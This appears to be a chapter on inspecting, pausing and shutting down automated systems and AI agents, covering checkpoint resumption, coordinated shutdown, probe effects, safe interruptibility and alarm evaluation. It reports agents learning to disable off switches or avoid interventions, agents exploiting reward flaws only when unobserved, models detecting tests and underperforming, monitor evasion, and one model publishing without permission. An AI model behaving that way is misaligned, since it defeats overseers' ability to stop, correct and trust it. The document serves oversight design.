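An agent is hardest to resume just after it has sent a request to another organization. Suppose the database agent pays for extra storage. If the system pays before saving its progress, a failure between the two steps leaves the payment out of the checkpoint, and the resumed agent pays again. If it records the payment first, a failure before it pays can leave the bill unpaid. *Safe to Resume?* (2026) concludes that changing the order cannot solve this problem, and that the agent's progress has to be linked to the outside action in some other way.

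One way to avoid paying twice is to give each payment a unique number, so that the bank pays only once if it receives the same number again. *ACRFence* (2026) explains that a language model restored from a checkpoint may generate a new number, so the bank accepts the repeated request as a new payment. The harness, rather than the model, should therefore create the number and save it before sending the request.

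The agent may also choose a different action after it resumes. If a manager has approved deleting one table, the harness should compare the agent's next request with the approved one and require new approval if they differ. Patel and colleagues discard the blocked request and let the agent choose again, which works when a person is giving the agent guidance but would make an earlier approval meaningless.

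Conditions outside the agent may also change during a pause. Passwords and permissions can expire, so the harness has to check them again. In Tallam's design, every delegated permission has a time limit. Other people may have edited the same files. Waghmare and Sufi tested a case in which someone else edited a file after the agent did. Restoring the whole file from a copy erased the later edit. Merging the versions kept it if the two edits were in separate paragraphs, and left the conflict for someone to resolve if they overlapped. Before a rollback, staff should therefore compare the current files with the ones the agent left, not only with the checkpoint.

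### Stopping the agent's work

None of Tallam's six operations ends a task permanently, and work an agent has started can continue after the agent stops. The database agent may have asked a second agent to clean up addresses, scheduled the deletion of the old database for Sunday, and started a program that restarts the move if it receives no signal from the agent for ten minutes. A pause can trigger that restart just as a shutdown can, because a paused agent also stops sending signals. The harness should suspend the delegated work along with the agent, or keep sending the signal until the inspection ends.

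For a complete stop, Lu proposes a coordinated shutdown. It was designed for test environments, but its steps apply equally to the company's agent:

1. While the agents work, the system records every task they start, delegate or schedule, and the permissions each task uses. The agents can't change these records.
2. When someone orders a stop, the shutdown program uses the records to find all related work.
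3. If a service has to continue, a trusted replacement takes over. The shutdown program disables anything that would start when the agent falls silent.
4. It stops the agent, cancels running and waiting tasks, disables schedules and revokes access.
5. It disables saved instructions and changed settings that could restart the work.
6. A separate verifier checks for running programs, waiting tasks and remaining access.

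The order matters most in the third step. If staff stop the database agent first, they have ten minutes to find the program that will restart the move. The verifier's check comes last because it should not delay an urgent stop. The verifier has to be independent of the shutdown program, which might report a task as cancelled merely because it sent the cancel command.

An effective shutdown depends on complete records. If they omit the second agent, it may carry on cleaning addresses. If they don't show which tasks belong to which agent, staff may have to stop unrelated work as well. Before a restart, Lu requires a check of the configuration and a review of any saved state the agent will reuse. Otherwise, the new run may begin with the same faulty instructions.

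Even a complete shutdown does not undo effects outside the company's reach, so Tallam wants explicit authorization before any action that nobody can compensate for. In one case at OpenAI, the long-running model published something without permission. Staff quickly withdrew it, but other people had already seen it and used it in their own work.

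## Checking whether the inspection changes the system's behaviour

Inspecting a system may change its behaviour, so what an inspector learns from a log, a pause or an alarm may not show how the system behaves at other times. Recording can slow a program down, an override can disturb a controller's memory, and a system that keeps learning may adapt to interruptions. A successful alarm can prevent the harm that would have shown it was correct, and a capable AI model may act differently if it recognizes that it is being observed. An operator can test for each effect, usually by comparing runs with and without the inspection.

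### The probe effect

Software that records a program's events usually runs on the same computer and uses some of that computer's processing time. *A Survey of Challenges for Runtime Verification from Advanced Application Domains* (2018) describes the probe effect, in which observing a system changes what it does or when it does it. Small delays matter most when several programs run at once and the result depends on which finishes first.

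Suppose one program at the invented water plant starts storing each new chlorine reading, and another starts calculating the dose 5 milliseconds later. If storing takes 4 milliseconds, the second program uses the new reading. If logging adds 2 milliseconds to the storing, the second program uses the old reading, so logging has caused a fault. Logging can also hide a fault. If storing takes 6 milliseconds, the second program normally uses the old reading. Logging that delays the second program's start by 2 milliseconds makes it use the new reading, but the fault returns when someone turns the logging off.

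Programmers call a fault that disappears when they look for it a heisenbug. *Understanding and Fixing Complex Faults in Embedded Cyberphysical Systems* (2021) warns that even printing messages to a screen can cause one, because programs that share the screen may start waiting for each other. According to *Is Parallel Programming Hard* (2017), recording tools designed to take very little time can still change the timing enough to hide faults.

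The delay varies widely. *ExecWeave* (2026) measured a tool that monitors the programs that AI agents run. On a very small task, the tool added a median of 408.8 percent to the running time, so the task took about five times as long. On a medium-sized task, it added 85.2 percent. Checking less often should disturb a system less, but it also misses more. When the tool checked for running programs every 20 milliseconds, it detected a program that lasted about 16 milliseconds in 18 of 30 runs. When it checked every 500 milliseconds, it never detected the program.

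By contrast, *Xtrace* (2026), a tool for tracing programs on graphics chips, lengthened their running time by at most 0.8 percent. It adds its recording instructions after compilation, the step that turns source code into machine instructions. Some other tools add theirs before compilation, which can hide part of the delay but produces a different program from the one the engineer wanted to observe. A small delay therefore does not by itself show that a recorder is passive.

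*Observation-Driven Configuration of Complex Software Systems* (2010) gives the stricter criterion that the system's behaviour and state should be the same with and without the probe. To test this, engineers run the system many times, switching the recording on or off for each run in random order. Runs without recording leave no log, so both sets need an outside measurement, such as a flow meter on the chlorine pump. Each set also needs enough runs, because a rare fault can be absent from one set by chance even if the recording makes no difference.

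Logging is closest to passive when the recorder has its own hardware and connections to the sensor and pump. If the recorder has to share the controller's computer, engineers should test the system with logging on and then leave it on. According to the 2018 survey, removing a probe from a real-time system can make the system miss deadlines, because its programs, though shorter, then use the processor's fast memory differently.

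Pausing a program disturbs it more than logging does. *Out-Of-Place debugging* (2018) points out that a pause can change the behaviour of programs that run side by side or have time limits. Changes the inspector makes during the pause may also remain in effect when the program resumes.

### What an override leaves in memory

A controller can also behave differently after an interruption because of what it remembers. *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides* (Conrad, Panda and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated drone that flies to a destination among ten other aircraft. Its sensors give incomplete information, so its neural network keeps a memory of earlier observations. In the main tests, a supervisor took over the steering for one or two seconds. The network's weights did not change, but its memory kept updating with observations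 from the supervisor's manoeuvres.

The team simulated each flight twice from the same starting conditions, once with the interruption and once without. In 15 percent of the pairs, only the interrupted drone collided after it regained control. In 23 percent, the interrupted drone failed to complete a flight that the other drone completed. The team left out pairs with a collision during the interruption or in the next 1.5 seconds, since the supervisor might have caused those collisions.

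The interrupted drone was also in a different place when it regained control, which could have caused some of the failures. To test the memory's effect separately, Conrad and colleagues copied the memory from the interrupted flight into the uninterrupted one. Later collisions rose by 4.6 percent even though the drone's position was unchanged, so the memory accounts for part of the harm. Erasing the memory after the interruption made the results worse, because it also removed useful information.

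Several short interruptions did less harm than one long one. A single two-second interruption led to lost flights in 48 percent of pairs, compared with about 30 percent for four half-second interruptions. The most effective remedy was to redesign the network so that it received a signal when someone had replaced its last command. The best design reduced collisions after an interruption by 74 percent.

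These figures come from a simplified two-dimensional simulation, and they count only pairs in which the interrupted flight did worse. In crowded airspace, a slight change of course can by chance turn a success into a failure, or the reverse. Anyone who repeats the test should therefore also count the pairs in which the interrupted flight did better.

The water plant's vendor could run a similar test if the chlorine controller uses earlier readings. If the controller keeps running during a hand-over, it stores chlorine levels produced by the fixed dose. Logging alone doesn't have this effect, because the controller's own doses still reach the water.

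### Learning to avoid interruptions

If a system continues to learn while in use, interruptions can change its behaviour permanently. The risk is clearest in reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries actions and learns which bring the most reward. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that earns a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. When it rains, which is half the time, staff shut the robot down and carry it inside, so it earns nothing. The average reward for going outside is therefore 0.5, and the robot learns to stay indoors, although its owner considers the outdoor work more important.

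Orseau and Armstrong treat an interruption as a temporary replacement of the agent's actions, not as part of its task. The probability of each action becomes

θI × (its probability under the interruption rule) + (1 − θI) × (its probability under the agent's own rule)

Here I indicates whether the situation calls for an interruption, and θ is the probability that a requested interruption takes effect. A learning method is safely interruptible if θ can rise to 1 while the agent still learns the best behaviour for a world without interruptions. Let V* be the future reward of that best behaviour and V the future reward of the agent's own rule if nobody interrupts it again. Both start from the situation the agent has reached after all earlier interruptions. The stronger version of the definition requires V* − V to shrink to zero over time. Such an agent does not learn to avoid or seek interruptions.

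Q-learning, a common method, meets this definition, but another called Sarsa does not. Both keep an estimate, Q, of the total future reward from each action in each situation. After each step, they move the estimate towards one of these targets:

- Q-learning: r + γ × the highest Q among the next actions
- Sarsa: r + γ × the Q of the next action actually taken

Here r is the reward just received, and γ reduces the weight of later rewards. In a simplified version of Orseau and Armstrong's proof, γ is 0.5 and a robot chooses between two stations. Station 1 gives a reward of 0.9 per step, so its value is 0.9 + 0.45 + 0.225 and so on, or 1.8 in total. Station 2 gives a reward of 1 per step, so its value is 2, but only if nobody interrupts the robot there. If staff interrupt at least half of the steps at station 2, and those steps give no reward, its value falls below 1.75.

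Q-learning still values station 2 at 2, because its target uses the value of the best next action even when staff force the robot to take another. Sarsa's target uses the forced actions, so its estimate falls below 1.8 and the robot learns to stay at station 1, where nobody interrupts it. Orseau and Armstrong correct this with a variant called Safe-Sarsa, whose target uses an action drawn from the robot's own rule instead of the forced one.

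The proof requires θ, the probability that an interruption takes effect, to start below 1, because if every interruption took effect from the start, the agent might never explore enough to learn the task. *Enter the Matrix* (2017) also notes that the result holds only if θ rises slowly enough. Under one schedule in the proof, an interruption fails to take effect at a given step with probability 1/√n after n visits to the same situation, which is 10 percent after 100 visits and 1 percent after 10,000. An emergency stop that fails this often would be unacceptable on a machine that could injure someone, so such a system should do this learning in simulation.

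Later work has changed the explanation of why some methods are safely interruptible. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) distinguished between off-policy methods such as Q-learning, which can learn about one behaviour while following another, and on-policy methods such as Sarsa, which learn about the behaviour they follow. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, showed that this distinction doesn't predict whether a method is safely interruptible. That depends on the quantity the method optimizes. For example, an on-policy version of Sarsa can ignore interruptions if its target uses the agent's intended next action.

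In one simulation, an agent could disable its off switch on the way to a goal. Of the four methods tested, Q-learning and the modified Sarsa left the switch alone. Ordinary Sarsa disabled it, as did an evolution strategy, a method that favours whichever variants earn the most total reward. In a second test, the agent could drink whisky for a small reward, after which many of its moves became random. Q-learning and the modified Sarsa drank the whisky, and the other two methods avoided it. An agent that ignores all changes to its actions ignores damage to itself as well as interruptions by a supervisor. The designer must therefore decide which changes the agent should learn from.

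Interruptions can also affect agents indirectly. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) explains that a group of cars may not be safely interruptible even if each car uses a method that would be safe on its own. This is because the cars learn from one another's behaviour, which the interruptions have changed. The paper proposes a separate definition of safe interruptibility for such groups.

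Some developers train systems to avoid interventions, on the assumption that fewer interventions mean better work. Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026), in *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, show how this can fail. In their simulation, a supervisor stopped a spacecraft whenever it descended too fast near the ground, and the spacecraft learned to avoid these stops by never landing. Their remedy combines the record of stops with an earlier version of the controller that already has some ability to do the task. An operator who sees fewer interruptions should check that the work still gets done before concluding that the system has improved.

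Orseau and Armstrong leave open a further problem with planned inspections. An agent that knows it will be stopped at 2 a.m. should not resist, but it should finish or secure its current work beforehand. It would not prepare in this way if it ignored all interruptions.

To test for learned avoidance, a developer can train two copies in simulation, one with interruptions and one without, then run both without interruptions. If the first copy is much less likely than the second to enter the situations in which staff used to intervene, it has probably learned to avoid them. The water plant's controller can't learn this way if its weights stay fixed. But if the vendor trains the next version on the plant's logs, past hand-overs become part of the training data, and the logging is no longer passive. Orseau and Armstrong warn that leaving out the interrupted periods is also likely to bias what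 the system learns.

### Alarms that prevent the harm they predict

Operators often judge a monitor by comparing its alarms with what happened afterwards, which is misleading if staff acted on the alarms and prevented the harm. In an invented example, 100 of a hospital's patients would deteriorate without an AI warning system. The system raises an alarm for 80 of them, and staff prevent harm to 60 of those 80. The records then contain only 40 harmed patients, 20 with an alarm and 20 without, so the system appears to detect 50 percent of deteriorations when it actually detects 80 percent. The alarms for the 60 patients who avoided harm look like false alarms. If staff had prevented harm in all 80 cases, the apparent detection rate would be zero.

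Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, studied this effect in simulations where the model's real accuracy stayed constant. When its alarms raised the probability of treatment by 16 percentage points, the observed detection rate was wrong by about 40 percent of its true value, and the observed share of alarms that were real by about 65 percent. A hospital that trusted these figures might retrain or abandon a model that worked.

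A doctor who treats a patient early often cannot find out whether the patient would have deteriorated, but the water plant's staff can often examine the fault itself. If they replay old readings to the suspended controller and it sets wrong doses, the alarm was right even if the town's water never got worse. They should record the result before anyone repairs the controller.

Hospitals can avoid the problem before launch with a silent trial. *A roadmap to implementing machine learning in healthcare* describes this setup, in which the model makes predictions on live data but staff don't receive them, like the shadow system at the water plant. The length of the trial depends on how common the outcome is and how far ahead the model predicts. A hospital with two deteriorations a week would need nearly a year to collect 100 cases. A measured detection rate of 80 percent would then have a 95 percent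 confidence interval from 71 to 87 percent. The trial provides no evidence about later changes in the patients or the model.

After launch, Ansari and colleagues propose estimating how many harms the alarms prevented. Written as numbers of patients, their formula is

detection rate = 1 − (harms without an alarm)/(recorded harms + prevented harms)

In the example, this gives 1 − 20/(40 + 60), or 80 percent. The hospital can't count the 60 prevented harms directly, but it can estimate them by comparing treatment before and after launch. Suppose staff treated 50 patients per 1,000 before and 200 after, and treatment prevents harm in 40 percent of those treated. The alarms then prevented 0.4 × (200 − 50) = 60 harms. If treatment actually prevented harm in 30 or 50 percent, the detection rate would be 76 or 83 percent, so a moderate error in the estimated treatment effect doesn't change the result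 much.

Estimating the treatment's effect is harder than this calculation suggests, because doctors may treat some patients based on signs that nobody recorded, and no test can rule this out. The method has worked in simulation, but it covers only yes-or-no outcomes and one prediction per patient or hospital stay, so it would not suit a monitor that updates its prediction ten times a day.

The hospital could instead withhold alarms for a random selection of patients and track their outcomes. Ansari and colleagues compare this to a permanent randomized trial and warn that it may put patients at risk once the alarms have become part of standard care. In the example, withholding alarms for a tenth of patients would lead to about six preventable harms. The hospital would learn the outcome of only about ten deteriorations, and if the model had detected eight, the confidence interval for its detection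 rate would run from 49 to 94 percent. Withholding alarms is easiest to defend before anyone knows whether they help, or when a delay does little harm. The water plant could randomly skip the more detailed logging, but it should not ignore an estimated 65 percent chance of a fault to improve its statistics.

An operator can check for this effect by comparing the share of alarms followed by harm in the silent trial with the share just after launch. A sharp fall within weeks, before the patients or the model have had much time to change, suggests that staff are preventing harm. Recording the outcomes is still passive, but once staff act on the alarms, the log no longer shows what would have happened without the alarms.

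### When a model recognizes that it is under observation

*International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) describes preliminary research in which AI systems sometimes detected that they were being tested and changed their behaviour. In a few demonstrations, models produced outputs that could mislead evaluators, for example by underperforming. A good test result is therefore weaker evidence of how such a model will behave in ordinary use, but these findings don't show how often the problem occurs there. Nor do the tests in which GPT-6 Astra evaded monitors, because testers had told it to avoid detection.

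Training can produce this difference even if the system doesn't understand that it is being tested. In another experiment by Langlois and Everitt, a supervisor simulated an agent's behaviour before letting it act, and intervened if the agent exploited a flaw in the reward. In all 100 training runs, the agent trained with an evolution strategy completed the task as intended in the simulation but exploited the flaw in the real task.

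Lu proposes silent monitoring, in which findings go only to people and to separate controls that can stop the agent. If the agent instead received a warning after each suspicious action, it might learn which actions the monitor flags. The disadvantage is that the agent may repeat a mistake that a short warning would have prevented. Evaluators may want to see what the agent does next in a contained test, but in a working system the same mistake could harm customers, so the controls have to block it.

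Lu presents the design for silent monitoring without an experiment, and warns that an agent may still recognize that it is under observation. The controls therefore have to work even if the agent knows about them.

To test whether signs of observation change an agent's behaviour, a developer can give it the same tasks with and without a notice that someone will review its work, choosing at random which runs include the notice. Suppose the agent breaks a rule in 20 of 400 runs without the notice and in 8 of 400 with it (invented figures). The difference is 3 percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about 0.5 to 5.5, so the notice probably has an effect. If a test finds no difference, the agent may have ignored the notice, or it may have recognized both sets of runs as tests.

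Logging an AI agent is passive only if the agent behaves the same whether or not it recognizes the logging. In ordinary use, an operator can reduce the risk of different behaviour by logging every session the same way, so that there are no unlogged sessions in which the agent could act differently. Tests can still differ from real work, so the operator should regularly compare the agent's logged behaviour on real tasks with its results on similar test tasks.
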